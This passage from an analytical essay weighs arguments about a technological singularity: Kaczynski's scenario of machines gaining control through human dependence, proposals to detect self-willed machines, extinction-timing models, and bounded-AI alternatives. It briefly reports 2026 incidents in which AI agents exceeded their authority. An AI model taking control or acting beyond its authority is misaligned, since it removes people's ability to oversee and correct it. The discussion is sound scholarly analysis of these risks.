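Benford gave no equation, but a simple one illustrates the point. A quantity that grows according to dx/dt = x² reaches infinity in a finite time. If we add a little friction, so that dx/dt = x² − 0.001x³, and start at x = 1, x levels off at 1,000. That is still a thousandfold gain, so friction could prevent a mathematical singularity and still leave a great gap between those who took part and everyone else.

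Benford thought a small group might pass beyond the others' view, but its members would still need physical necessities and would have to protect these from an outraged and envious majority. He also expected most people to be barely aware of what had happened, which is hard to reconcile with their outrage. He was mainly describing a limit on the singularity, not condemning it. But the limit protects the majority only while the small group needs them, and robots that could farm, mine and build would end that need.

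Joy quotes Moravec, who argued that in a completely free market, robotic industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Moravec compared this with the joining of North and South America, after which northern mammals wiped out almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He thought governments could delay this outcome for people by taxing the robot industries, keeping them in comfort "perhaps for a long while".

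The tax could be low. If output grew 200-fold, as in Hall's lower estimate for ten years of rapid growth, a 1 percent tax would raise twice the world's present output. The difficulty would be political, because the owners of the machines would have to keep paying people whose labour they no longer needed.

Vinge had hoped that improving human minds would be safer than building artificial ones, since people could take part in the change. He decided that enhancing people would create "a rather sinister elite", because humans evolved to treat competition as deadly. He thought a machine designed from scratch might be kinder.

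The sociologist James Hughes, who directed the IEET, thought democratic politics could deal with much of this. Hughes (2007), in *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, expects greater-than-human machine minds within fifty years and proposes several conditions for living with them:

- Designers should try to give machines the ability to recognise human feelings and relate to them.
- Governments and security firms should develop ways to detect and counter self-willed machines, building on the networks that deal with computer viruses.
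- People should enhance their own minds so that they have a chance of competing.
- As machines replace workers, everyone should receive a "social wage" from what the robots produce.
- Machines that can understand and obey the obligations of a democratic society should be able to own property and vote.
- Any mind, human or machine, should need a licence for abilities as dangerous as a car or a weapon, and only accountable democratic governments should control anything comparable to a bomb.

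Some of these conditions need more work. A machine that could copy itself a million times before an election would have a million votes, so giving machines the vote would require a limit on copying. The social wage would have to come early, because a strike is no threat to an employer who doesn't need workers. Hughes himself saw a problem with detection, since the police would probably need powerful AI of their own. He compared controlling it to a soldier trying to control an elephant on a battlefield.

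Hughes still believed that a good singularity was possible, and he looked forward to a life of leisure. But he told a conference of singularity enthusiasts that delaying the singularity might sometimes be better than being dead. He also raised the possibility of banning some technologies.

### Survival without a say

A passage in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* troubled Joy most, and he did not learn until he turned the page that Ted Kaczynski had written it. He called Kaczynski's bombings murderous but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

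Kaczynski argues that machines could gain control without seizing it or anyone deciding to hand it over. People would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions were better. Eventually society would be too complicated for humans to run, and people would depend on the machines so much that switching them off "would amount to suicide".

Kaczynski also considers what would happen if a small elite kept control of the machines. If its members were kind, they would meet everyone's physical needs and give each person a wholesome hobby. But life would be so purposeless that the elite would have to engineer people, biologically or psychologically, to be satisfied with it. He thinks these people might be happy, but would be no freer than domestic animals.

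Losing meaning is different from losing agency. The best reply to the worry about meaning is that people already enjoy many things that machines do better. Millions of people still play chess, though a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Parents read bedtime stories to their children without being the best readers available. This reply is strong, but it doesn't cover everything people value in their work. A doctor whose patients would die without her has a purpose that a hobby may not replace.

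The chess example helps much less with agency, because nothing else depends on who wins the game. A society could reserve some decisions for people even if machines would make them better, much as democracies let ordinary voters rather than experts choose a government. Some of those decisions would be worse as a result, and the society might fall behind others that delegated more.

Joy discussed his fears with the computer designer Danny Hillis, who said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis is probably right, but people can get used to bad conditions too, and Kaczynski expects them to lose control through this kind of gradual change.

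Vinge found even his best case unsettling. In it, humans become their own successors, treat unaltered people kindly, and live as long as they like. But minds could also copy and merge parts of themselves, and a person's self-awareness could grow or shrink to suit the problem. He thought this era "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes separate and stable minds. If he is right, it's hard to call the outcome either good or bad. Joy was less hesitant, and doubted that people who moved into machines would still be human in any sense we understand.

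### What people say they want

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* mentions concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedom to human extinction. The institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, released it on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support.

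In 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015 signatures on its website. According to the institute's newsletter, the signatories include eight Nobel laureates and political figures as different as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The Daily Beast reported that the computer scientist Stuart Russell, writing about the statement, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His description fits the condition about safety, but the condition about public support is broader. People could accept that a superintelligence was perfectly safe and still refuse it because they feared inequality or a pointless life. The prohibition also has no end date, so it would be permanent if either condition were never met.

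Signatures on a statement don't measure what share of the public agrees with it, because people choose whether to sign. Polls are better for that, though the ones below cover only the United States. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. After reading a description of superhuman AI as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks, 64 percent said that nobody should develop it, either ever (30 percent) or until it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. Only 16 percent wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

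The Future of Life Institute published this survey, and the description respondents read may have influenced their answers. They read that many AI researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. But they also read about enormous benefits, and 67 percent agreed that solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to build such systems. Of those who knew most about what current systems can do, 79 percent called possible extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of those who knew least.

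In the same survey, 64 percent supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute polled 1,004 likely voters in February 2026. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports that 69 percent of them wanted at least a temporary prohibition on superintelligence. The institute's *New Poll* (2026) explains that respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements. This format can push undecided people towards one side.

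Other organisations asked about AI in general or about regulation:

- AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. They preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered.
- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a survey of 2,051 adults from September 2026. Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.
- AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) presents another September survey of US adults. According to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 percent chose "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

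The AP-NORC figure does not measure opposition to a singularity, because someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still want a superintelligence eventually. Many people who want AI slowed but not stopped might accept a singularity on better terms.

The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in which 57 percent of Americans said AI was bad for society and 42 percent said it was good. Asked about particular dangers, 62 percent saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, which is the dependence on machines that Kaczynski described. Fewer saw a high risk of greater inequality (54 percent) or human extinction (33 percent).

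### Unwanted but likely

In the Bryson Gillette survey, 67 percent of respondents expected somebody to develop superhuman AI, and 64 percent opposed doing so under present conditions. These answers are consistent, because a superintelligence that went wrong would also harm people who had no say in building it. Developers may race because each expects the others to, even if all of them would prefer to hold back. The fact that an outcome would be terrible makes it less likely only if people recognise the danger in time and can act together. Proving that a singularity is likely would not answer any of the objections to it.

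If the main danger is loss of control, a later singularity could be acceptable, because researchers would have longer to learn how to give machines the right goals. A slower one would leave more time to correct mistakes. Vinge was less hopeful because he thought confining the machines was impractical in principle, but even he would have been more comfortable if the singularity were a thousand years away instead of twenty.

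Waiting could make misuse less likely, because defences might improve, or more likely, because knowledge would spread and equipment would get cheaper. If the number of groups able to build a self-copying weapon rose from 10,000 to 100,000, with the same small risk from each, the chance of an attack in any year would rise from 10 percent to 63 percent. Joy concluded that people should forgo some knowledge altogether.

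The date matters much less to someone who objects that a singularity would divide people. A singularity that enriched only a few owners would be just as unfair in 2100 as in 2030, unless people had used the extra time to agree on something like Hughes's social wage. A slow transition would help more directly than a late one, because workers would keep their bargaining power for longer.

For someone worried about agency, a slow singularity might be worse than a fast one, because people are less likely to resist a change they hardly notice. Anyone who thinks a life without real decisions or necessary work is bad has no reason to welcome a singularity later either. They would want a future in which machines became very useful but people still had to run the world themselves.

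## Whether the future requires a singularity

Anyone who rejects a singularity at any speed needs some other future to hope for. Some advocates of a singularity reply that the alternatives are worse than they look, so people have to accept the risk of one. They may mean that humanity needs a singularity to survive, to solve great problems such as poverty and disease, or to reach its full potential. Each of these claims fails if people can reach the same end without a singularity, even if more slowly.

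### Brin's awful alternative

The science fiction writer David Brin made the survival claim in his 1998 comments on Vinge. He believed in "the high likelihood of a coming singularity" because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". He argued that the means of mass destruction were spreading so fast among nations, groups and individuals that only a rapid growth in sanity and wisdom could save us. Two years later, Joy started from much the same fear but concluded that people should give up the dangerous research.

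Brin treats the badness of the alternative as evidence that a singularity is likely, when it is only a strong reason to try to bring one about. The danger could make a singularity more likely indirectly, if governments recognised it, decided that a superintelligence was the remedy and managed to build one, but that prediction about governments needs its own evidence.

Twelve years later, Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, called a singularity the "most likely non-catastrophic outcome" for the fairly near future. This claim leaves room for a future with neither a singularity nor a catastrophe. It would be true, for example, if the chances were 50 percent for a catastrophe, 30 percent for a singularity and 20 percent for an ordinary future.

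Brin's argument has another gap, since he says we need wisdom but a singularity would guarantee only intelligence. Nielsen (2024), a physicist, shares Brin's premise in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, where he describes technology as a force "democratizing Armageddon". He worries about "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap, simple instructions that would let a small group with ordinary education and resources do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows such a recipe today, but he thinks somebody will probably find one if research continues under present institutions, and that a superintelligence would greatly speed up the discovery. Even a perfectly obedient machine would be a disaster in the hands of a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that sought weapons to kill nearly everyone.

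Nielsen offers this as an opinion and admits that people's intuitions about it vary with their training. He also notes that the order of inventions matters, since a weapon is much less dangerous if the defence already exists. A superintelligence might therefore save humanity from Brin's danger or hasten it, depending on who controlled it and what they asked for first.

Brin wrote that a singularity cannot happen in a society with only forces pulling it apart. If that is right, some of the wisdom must come first, and a singularity can't be its only source. He gave much of the credit for past progress to science, democracy and free markets, which hold people accountable to one another and are lesser means to the same end as a singularity.

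### Now, later or never

Brin gives no probabilities, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that every year brings a 0.2 percent risk of human extinction from causes such as engineered germs and nuclear war. Over a century the risk is about 18 percent, which leaves an 82 percent chance of survival without a singularity. Suppose also that a singularity carries a one-off 10 percent risk of extinction but ends all the other risks if it goes well. Going ahead at once then gives a 90 percent chance of surviving the century. Waiting 20 years, while safety research cuts the risk of the transition to 5 percent, gives a chance of about 91 percent (0.998²⁰ × 0.95).

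On these assumptions, humanity's odds are clearly worse without a singularity, but it has no reason to hurry. Other assumptions give different answers:

| Assumption | Go ahead now | Wait 20 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 90% | 91% | 82% |
| Background risk is 0.4% a year | 90% | 88% | 67% |
| Waiting cuts the transition risk only to 8% | 90% | 88% | 82% |
| A singularity only halves the background risk | 81% | 84% | 82% |
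| Ordinary measures cut the background risk to 0.05% a year | 90% | 94% | 95% |

Going ahead immediately is better than waiting if the background risk is above about 0.27 percent a year, or if 20 years of research would leave the transition risk above about 6.3 percent, but nobody can measure either risk that precisely.

The last row matters most for the survival claim. If vaccines, arms control and better monitoring of laboratories could make the background risk small enough, humanity would be safest over the century without a singularity. Over two centuries at 0.05 percent a year, however, the chance of surviving without one falls to 90 percent, and the transition looks better again.

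Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, takes this reasoning to its logical conclusion. If the background risk never falls below some fixed level, humanity is certain to die out eventually, so it should launch a superintelligence at some point, however dangerous the launch is. This version of the survival claim depends entirely on the assumption that the risk has a fixed minimum. If the background risk instead started at 0.2 percent a year and halved every 50 years, humanity would have about an 87 percent chance of surviving forever.

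In Binder's model, waiting pays as long as the chance of a safe launch grows proportionally faster than the background risk eats into survival. If the background risk is h a year and research reduces the transition risk at a steady rate r, the best moment to launch is when the transition risk has fallen to

h / (h + r)

In the illustrative example, r is about 3.5 percent a year, so the best time for the transition is when its risk is about 5.5 percent, after 17 or 18 years. If safety improves by 10 percent a year and the background risk is 0.1 percent, humanity should wait until the transition risk falls to about 1 percent.

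A government may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. If it saw a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war, by the same formula it should launch once the risk fell to about 9 percent. Binder points out that safety research could then backfire. If researchers published a technique that cut the risk from 15 percent to 8, the government would launch, although humanity would do better to wait.

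### Whose survival?

Individuals face a far higher background risk than the species does, because they grow old. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive now. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because people can safely decline to play.

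His simplest model again compares expected years of life, with an average of 40 years left now and 1,400 after a successful launch. Launching at once then raises life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97 percent. The threshold is this high mainly because the model assumes a cure for ageing. If people gained only 20 extra years, it would drop to 33 percent.

Bostrom has since explained that he means only that life expectancy would rise even if the risk were as high as 97 percent, not that such a risk is acceptable. The distinction matters because life expectancy would also rise if a launch were certain to kill 97 percent of people and gave the rest 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would call an improvement in human life.

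His model of timing has nearly the same form as Binder's, but the loss from waiting is now an individual death rate of 2.5 percent a year. If safety improves by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk of extinction has fallen to about 19 percent, compared with about 1 percent in Binder's model at the same rate of progress. Almost all of the difference comes from whose survival each model is designed to protect.

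The best delay depends on the pace of safety research in an unexpected way. If the risk starts at 50 percent, Bostrom's formula gives these results:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | none |
| 10% | about 9 years |
| 50% | about 4 years |
| 90% | about 20 months |

Waiting is pointless if research is making no progress, and it needn't last long if research is quick. Bostrom adds that people who value distant years less should usually wait longer, because they have less to gain from centuries of extra life. However, if they expect life after the transition to be much better, discounting gives them a reason to want it sooner. The old, the sick and the poor should want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, other things being equal. Giving extra weight to the worst off in policy shortens the best delay further.

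Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarises Bostrom's paper as a case for pursuing superintelligence even at some risk to the species. Bostrom's practical advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is more specific. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after the first fully capable system exists, when researchers can test the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing, often for some months or a few years, before full deployment. Anthropic's six-week delay came at a different stage, before it had trained its next model.

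Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm. It might push the work into the military or into less cooperative countries. Hardware and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI leaps forward when it ends. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He thinks a leading developer would avoid many of these problems if it used its lead to pause only until a rival caught up.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he should be more eager for AI than a 20-year-old under Bostrom's model, but he fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. The disagreement is partly about facts, because people who expect waiting to reduce a very high risk should also wait under Bostrom's model. It is also about values, because many people would accept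 a shorter life to give their grandchildren, or humanity in general, a better chance.

In a note at the top of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom accepts that a full answer would have to include factors he leaves out, among them the risk to humanity's whole future.

Bostrom's argument does not establish that even people alive now need a singularity. They need a treatment for ageing, and a superintelligence is one way to get it. He considers what would happen if people became confident that, within five years, medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 percent without a superintelligence. Fewer people would then die during a 50-year wait than would die during a ten-year wait now, so there would be much less reason to hurry and a long delay might make sense.

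### Great problems and full potential

Most other great problems seem to need even less. Oxford Martin School's *Nano-solutions for the 21st century* links poverty, pollution, climate change and the shortage of clean water to the physical technology people use to produce energy and goods. It proposes atomically precise manufacturing, Drexler's later name for molecular manufacturing, as the key to changing that technology. Whether or not this is right, the proposal calls for better factories, which don't have to be more intelligent than people.

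Foresight Institute's *What Foresight is about* makes a similar case from economic growth. It argues that if a nanofactory could copy itself in a year and a half, the physical economy could grow at roughly the pace of Moore's law, and that growth of 70 percent a year would make climate change look "pretty trivial". Growth that fast would make sea walls and clean power stations easy to afford, but it would not bring back extinct species, and new factories could do a lot of damage before anyone paid to repair it.

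Hall had already conceded that existing technology could end hunger and much disease if governments allowed people to use it. Ageing is the best candidate for a problem that people can't solve without far greater intelligence, because nobody has a cure. The lack of a cure is weak evidence, though, since nobody had a cure for bacterial infections in 1900 either.

The full-potential claim depends on what counts as potential. If it includes thoughts that no human brain could have, the claim is true by definition, since only greater-than-human minds could have them. Bostrom (2003) offers a more concrete version in *Astronomical waste*, arguing that with very advanced technology the accessible universe could support an enormous number of happy people, and that every year of delay prevents some of those lives.

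Bostrom concluded that people who count all future lives equally should maximise the safety of development rather than its speed, even though the argument about ageing favours haste. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a delay of 20 years would lose 0.000002 percent of that time. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, 500,000 times as much.

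Superintelligence could also arrive without a singularity. Even if only superhuman minds could settle other galaxies, people could take 1,000 years to develop them, understanding each step before taking the next. They could then reach the same future without any period of change too fast for them to understand. The delay would matter very little to a civilisation with a billion years ahead of it, provided it survived those 1,000 years.

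### Four other futures

Treder raised the least dramatic alternative as a possibility: progress would roll on "slowly and bumpily" while society adapted gradually and muddled through as it always had. He wasn't forecasting this, and he advised people to prepare for worse. Such a future would keep the ordinary benefits of growth, which at 2 percent a year would raise income per person sevenfold in a century. It would not bring sudden abundance or larger minds, and most people now alive would probably die at about the usual age. It would also leave the background risk to ordinary politics.

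Molecular manufacturing with narrow AI, systems that each do a limited range of tasks, would change much more. Hall listed several technologies that could help build their own successors, including robots that make robots, desktop fabricators and software well short of true AI. Together they could transform production while people still did most of the thinking. People would still have material abundance, clean energy and whatever medicine human researchers could design, but without superhuman discovery, a cure for ageing might take much longer. This future also requires nanofactories, or at least factories that can copy themselves, and nobody has built either.

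Drexler came to a different view of AI. In EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he describes AI systems as services, which perform tasks for people "in bounded time with bounded resources". One service might translate a text and another design a circuit. Research and development is also a set of tasks, many of them narrow and technical, so services could automate it. Together, services could eventually do everything a human can do and more, at a superintelligent level, without any single machine that has plans of its own.

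Drexler's proposal keeps nearly all the promised benefits and gives up only the all-purpose agent. But it may not prevent a singularity. If services did most research at superhuman speed, change could come faster than people could understand it, even if every service stopped when its task was done. The proposal mainly addresses the fear that one machine will take control, and does much less to address the fear that nobody will be in control.

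Proposals from 2025 and 2026 try to set limits on AI in advance. In February 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would form theories about the world, answer questions and estimate how uncertain each answer was, but would have no goals. The following month the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argued against building any system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thought a program could safely be excellent at designing proteins, even with little supervision, if it couldn't do much else. OpenAI's proposed limits of November 2026 would loosen over time, so they would delay superintelligence more than prevent it.

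The futurist David Wood had defended a similar idea in his blog post *Preventing unsafe superintelligence* (dw2, 2024). He thinks "passive AIs", kept below superintelligence, could deliver the main economic and humanitarian benefits, including green energy, food, healthcare and education. Countries that gave up part of their own AI programmes would be guaranteed a share of those benefits.

Bounded tools would still allow much of the promised progress in medicine and science, because people could ask the questions and act on the answers. Progress would be somewhat slower, since the steps left to people would delay the rest. Machines would also not run companies or laboratories alone, which some people would count as an advantage. Wood assumes that passive AI will be good enough to solve the great problems, but nobody has tested that on a problem as hard as ageing.

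### Would someone go further?

A common objection is that none of these futures would last, because competition would reward whoever went beyond the agreed limits. This objection applies much more to some of them than to others. Treder's future needs no restraint if progress is slow because the research is hard, since rivals would have no shortcut to take. Its weakness is that AI has recently improved much faster than "slowly and bumpily" suggests.

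Hall's future looks the least stable. Nanofactories would make computing extremely cheap, and Bostrom argued in 1998 that superintelligence would then follow fairly soon. Keeping AI narrow would require controlling what every nanofactory made. That might be possible if each one had to fetch its designs from a central server, as Merkle proposed, because the server's operator could withhold designs for supercomputers. But a single nanofactory that worked without the server would defeat this restriction.

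A programmer could easily turn Drexler's services into an agent by connecting several of them, giving the combination a goal and letting it run. Companies already sell agents that work in roughly this way. The incidents of 2026, in which agents exceeded their authority, show that agents don't always stay within the intended limits of a task. But people who already have superhuman services would gain less from an agent than people without them, and they could use those services to defend themselves against one.

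A Scientist AI is vulnerable to the same trick. Someone could repeatedly ask it which action would best achieve a goal and have another program carry out the answers. Bounded tools therefore need rules about use as well as design. Wood favours an international agreement with restrictions like those in *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI. The plan would prohibit AI systems that can break out of their environment or improve other AI systems at machine speed, and would require licences for training, computing power and applications.

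Wood takes seriously the objection that a pause may not be stable. It might hold while only a few countries can train the most capable models, but better hardware and software will spread that ability. If the cost of a given training run halved every year, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in ten years. He replies that narrow AI could also improve monitoring, that fewer people will want to build an unsafe superintelligence once they understand the danger, and that the promise of abundance from passive AI will make the agreement attractive.

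The point about monitoring is good as long as training needs large data centres, but much weaker if training can ever be done on equipment that anyone can buy. Wood's points about motives assume that people will come to agree about the danger, but a single developer who doubts the danger could still break the agreement. He allows for failure by keeping other options open. If the science of predicting what AI systems can do goes badly, he would halt all improvements in AI, and if it goes well, he might let one global body build a superintelligence.

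Even if the objection is right and an agreement on bounded tools would collapse after 20 years, the agreement would still have supplied the 20 years of waiting in the illustrative calculation, so a future doesn't have to be permanent to be worth choosing. Those years would be especially valuable if the tools helped researchers make the transition safer or stop epidemics. But if the tools also helped small groups design germs, raising the background risk from 0.2 to 0.4 percent a year, humanity would have been slightly safer going ahead with the transition at the start.

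## What calling it inevitable does to the debate

People who expect competition to break every limit on AI often treat the technology's course as beyond anyone's control. The general form of this view is technological determinism, the doctrine that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt to the results. Vinge comes close to this doctrine, but he names competition between people as the cause, which people can investigate and perhaps change.

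In *No Future for Nanotechnology?*, Nordmann (2008) describes three views of the future, which he takes from Armin Grunwald, a German researcher in technology assessment. Determinists think the future is already fixed and that whatever is technically possible will eventually exist. Others think the future is open and that our decisions make it. The third view, the evolutionary one, is that nobody can predict the future, but earlier decisions limit what people can choose now. For example, a city that has spread out around its roads can't switch to trams in a year, even though nothing forced it to choose cars.

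Grunwald offers no test to show which view is correct. He argues that people who have to act, unlike people who only observe, must assume they can shape technology, even if this turns out to be an illusion. This doesn't show that determinism is false, but it is sensible advice, because a minister who wrongly thinks she has no influence gives up a real choice, which is worse than wasting some effort by overestimating her influence.

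### Four stories about nanotechnology

The philosopher Sparrow (2007) argues in *Revolutionary and Familiar, Inevitable and Precarious* that enthusiasts for nanotechnology often contradict themselves to suit their aims. They call the technology revolutionary when they want to excite people or raise money, and familiar when people become afraid of it. They call its development inevitable when someone proposes to regulate it, and precarious when they want funding or a change in the law.

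Many of his examples of the revolutionary story come from American government documents. One predicted that nanotechnology would affect health, wealth and security at least as much as antibiotics, integrated circuits and man-made polymers combined had in the twentieth century. Smalley, who thought molecular assemblers impossible, quoted a similar prediction to Congress with approval, so the story was not confined to Drexler's supporters.

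To make nanotechnology sound familiar, the researcher Doug Perovic pointed out that car tyres are black because they contain trillions of nanoscale carbon particles. A textbook mentioned that fourth-century Roman glassmakers made glass containing tiny particles of silver and gold. These facts are true but not very reassuring. Other writers noted that everyone already breathes nanoparticles from diesel exhaust, but Sparrow replies that some of those particles kill thousands of people a year. Engineered particles also have more uniform sizes and structures, so they may behave differently.

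A business primer put the inevitable story most plainly, saying that the question was "not if nanotechnology is going to happen but when". For the precarious story, Sparrow cites the report that announced the US National Nanotechnology Initiative. Its title promised "the Next Industrial Revolution", but the report argued that the government has to pay for basic research because companies avoid it as too risky.

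A technology that was certain to arrive would need neither subsidies nor friendlier laws. Enthusiasts answer that it will certainly arrive somewhere, but a particular country may miss out on the profits. Sparrow doubts that this removes the contradiction, because each country's research is part of the world's, and laws and attitudes that stop a technology in one place can spread. His reply is strongest for countries that do a lot of the research. If Australia, where he works, had given up nanotechnology in 2007, it would have made little difference elsewhere, but an American withdrawal would have slowed the whole field.

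He also describes how opponents of regulation tend to retreat from one claim to another. They first say that new technology is good, then that nobody can stop it, and finally that no existing political movement is strong enough to stop it. The first claim gives a reason to want the technology but doesn't show that it will arrive, which was also the flaw in Brin's argument. Even if the last claim is true now, an election could change that.

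Sparrow doesn't try to settle whether any of the four stories is true. He accepts that careful versions of them might be compatible, and that most contributors use only one story from each pair. This weakens the charge that contributors use contradictory stories when it suits them. If one scientist calls nanotechnology inevitable and another calls it precarious, they may just disagree. He also notes that critics of nanotechnology use the same stories in roughly the opposite way, stressing its revolutionary nature to arouse fear.

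### Applying the test to AI

Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 is a fair subject for Sparrow's test because one person wrote it. He treats AI as inevitable when he claims that a halt is infeasible, and he also claims that a halt is undesirable, which is where opponents of regulation usually start. His warning about authoritarian states presents the American lead as precarious, but not AI itself.

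These positions are consistent, since a delay could be possible even if a halt is not, and the essay announced a delay. But Sparrow's objection to separating the national question from the global one applies here too, because as long as American companies lead, their decisions affect when the whole world reaches a given level of AI. The test also shows that the claim that a halt is infeasible needs more evidence. Amodei could be wrong about that even if he is right that a halt is undesirable, and a reader convinced that a halt is undesirable may accept too easily that it is infeasible.

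Altman's July 2026 remark that the world was in the singularity but still on one smooth curve combines the other pair of stories. Both can be true, because steady growth can transform a society within a lifetime. But a government may look for emergency powers if it hears "singularity" and do nothing if it hears "the same curve as before".

Sparrow sums up the usual attitude of enthusiasts as "The future is coming, we'd better get ready for it." Clark (2026) expresses a milder version in *Import AI 458*, which introduces a lecture at Oxford on how to "deal with the success of AI as a technology". The wording assumes that success and leaves people to choose how to respond.

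### From "if" to "when"

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, noticed a similar habit among people who worry about the ethics of new technology and calls it the "if and then" syndrome. A writer begins with something that might happen, continues with a consequence that demands attention now, and by the end of the sentence is treating the possibility as something on its way. Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics* describes this shift as the central rhetorical trick of speculative ethics.

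His clearest example concerns ageing. One can reasonably say that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But saying that anyone who questions immortality research today is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed, turns a remote possibility into a duty to support that research.

Nordmann contrasts this with global warming. People first asked whether the warming trend was real and whether they could change it, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water. He thinks commentators on human enhancement skipped the question of whether the trend was real. Some did so by extrapolating from a few years of progress, as with the brain-machine interfaces he discussed elsewhere.

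Nordmann considers ethical concern a scarce resource that people should not waste on incredible futures. While ethicists discussed machines controlled by thought, surgeons were already putting electrodes into patients' brains to treat tremors and severe depression. These devices can change a person's mood as soon as they are switched on. Radio tags and networked sensors were spreading through everyday surroundings, and industry was developing new nanomaterials. Nordmann thinks these less spectacular technologies deserve the attention, and compares the new materials to plastics, one of the most consequential inventions of the twentieth century.

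Preparing for an unlikely event can be reasonable if the event would be grave enough. Suppose a government can save 1,000 lives for certain by spending a sum on a present danger. It could instead spend the money preparing for a disaster that would kill a million people, and so halve the deaths if it happened. If the disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening, preparing for it saves 5,000 lives on average and is the better choice. If the chance is 0.1 percent, preparing saves only 500 on average, and the money is better spent on the present danger.

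This answers the claim that remote possibilities don't deserve attention, but it also supports Nordmann's demand to keep the "if". The right choice depends on whether the probability of disaster is above or below 0.2 percent, and writing as though the disaster were certain leaves that probability out.

*Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* gives a different defence of speculation, drawing on the history of environmental ethics. Speculation can bring out values and questions that people would otherwise overlook, and suggest new ways to see a problem. Nordmann could accept much of this, since he does not object to using immortality or enhanced minds as thought experiments, provided nobody mistakes them for foresight.

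One of Nordmann's examples has aged badly. In 2006 Bostrom wrote that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI rested on a big assumption, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann took this as a demand to treat something as likely because nobody could rule it out. After twenty years of progress in AI, Bostrom's advice looks prudent. Nordmann was right about many of the promises made for nanotechnology, but thinking about AI early would have been a better use of attention than he allowed.

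Nordmann also says that people can recognise a reasonable extrapolation by checking whether the vision underwrites research that already has funding. Companies now spend enormous sums with superintelligence as their stated aim, so by that standard it has become a present issue, whether or not they succeed.

### Disagreements about history

Some of the confidence in an inevitable future comes from assumptions about the past. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, compare "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, with "skeptics", who doubt that it can or will. Each camp has a strong wing that claims near certainty and a weaker one that talks about probabilities or models. (The strong skeptics are mostly certain that nobody can make useful long-range forecasts.)

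Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, conclude that technical knowledge can't settle the dispute. They trace it to three questions:

- Can a non-biological intelligence exist, and would people recognise it?
- How far back should a forecaster look, and how far ahead?
- Will innovation speed up, continue steadily or slow down?

People who may be equally knowledgeable about AI disagree on the second question. Kurzweil begins his curve of growing order with the Big Bang, while the economist Daron Acemoglu limits his forecast to ten years. Skeptics can also be overconfident about history. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected use to level off at about 72 percent, but the American figure has since reached about 92 percent.

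Fisher and Severini also criticise Bostrom's use of expert surveys in *Superintelligence*. Only 31 percent of the people approached for the more recent survey replied, and about 68 percent of respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run. People who think human-level AI is a serious prospect were probably more likely to answer. Fisher and Severini infer that older ideas about the singularity shaped the answers, but the surveys did not test that.

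They interpret prominent works from each side to reconstruct the assumptions behind them. This is a good way to find hidden premises, but it can't show how many experts hold each view, or whether beliefs about history cause their forecasts. Someone might become convinced of a forecast by using an AI system and adopt a theory of history afterwards.

Their account also makes the case for transformation look harder to make than it is. They say its advocates must show that technology will keep progressing exponentially. Kurzweil's argument does depend on that, but Good's requires only a machine that improves machine design, with large enough returns from each improvement. Research by AI can also be useful without "real" understanding. The third question is partly empirical. Economists in 2026 were already estimating whether AI research was productive enough to speed itself up, although their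 data were poor.

### Forecasts that help to fulfil themselves

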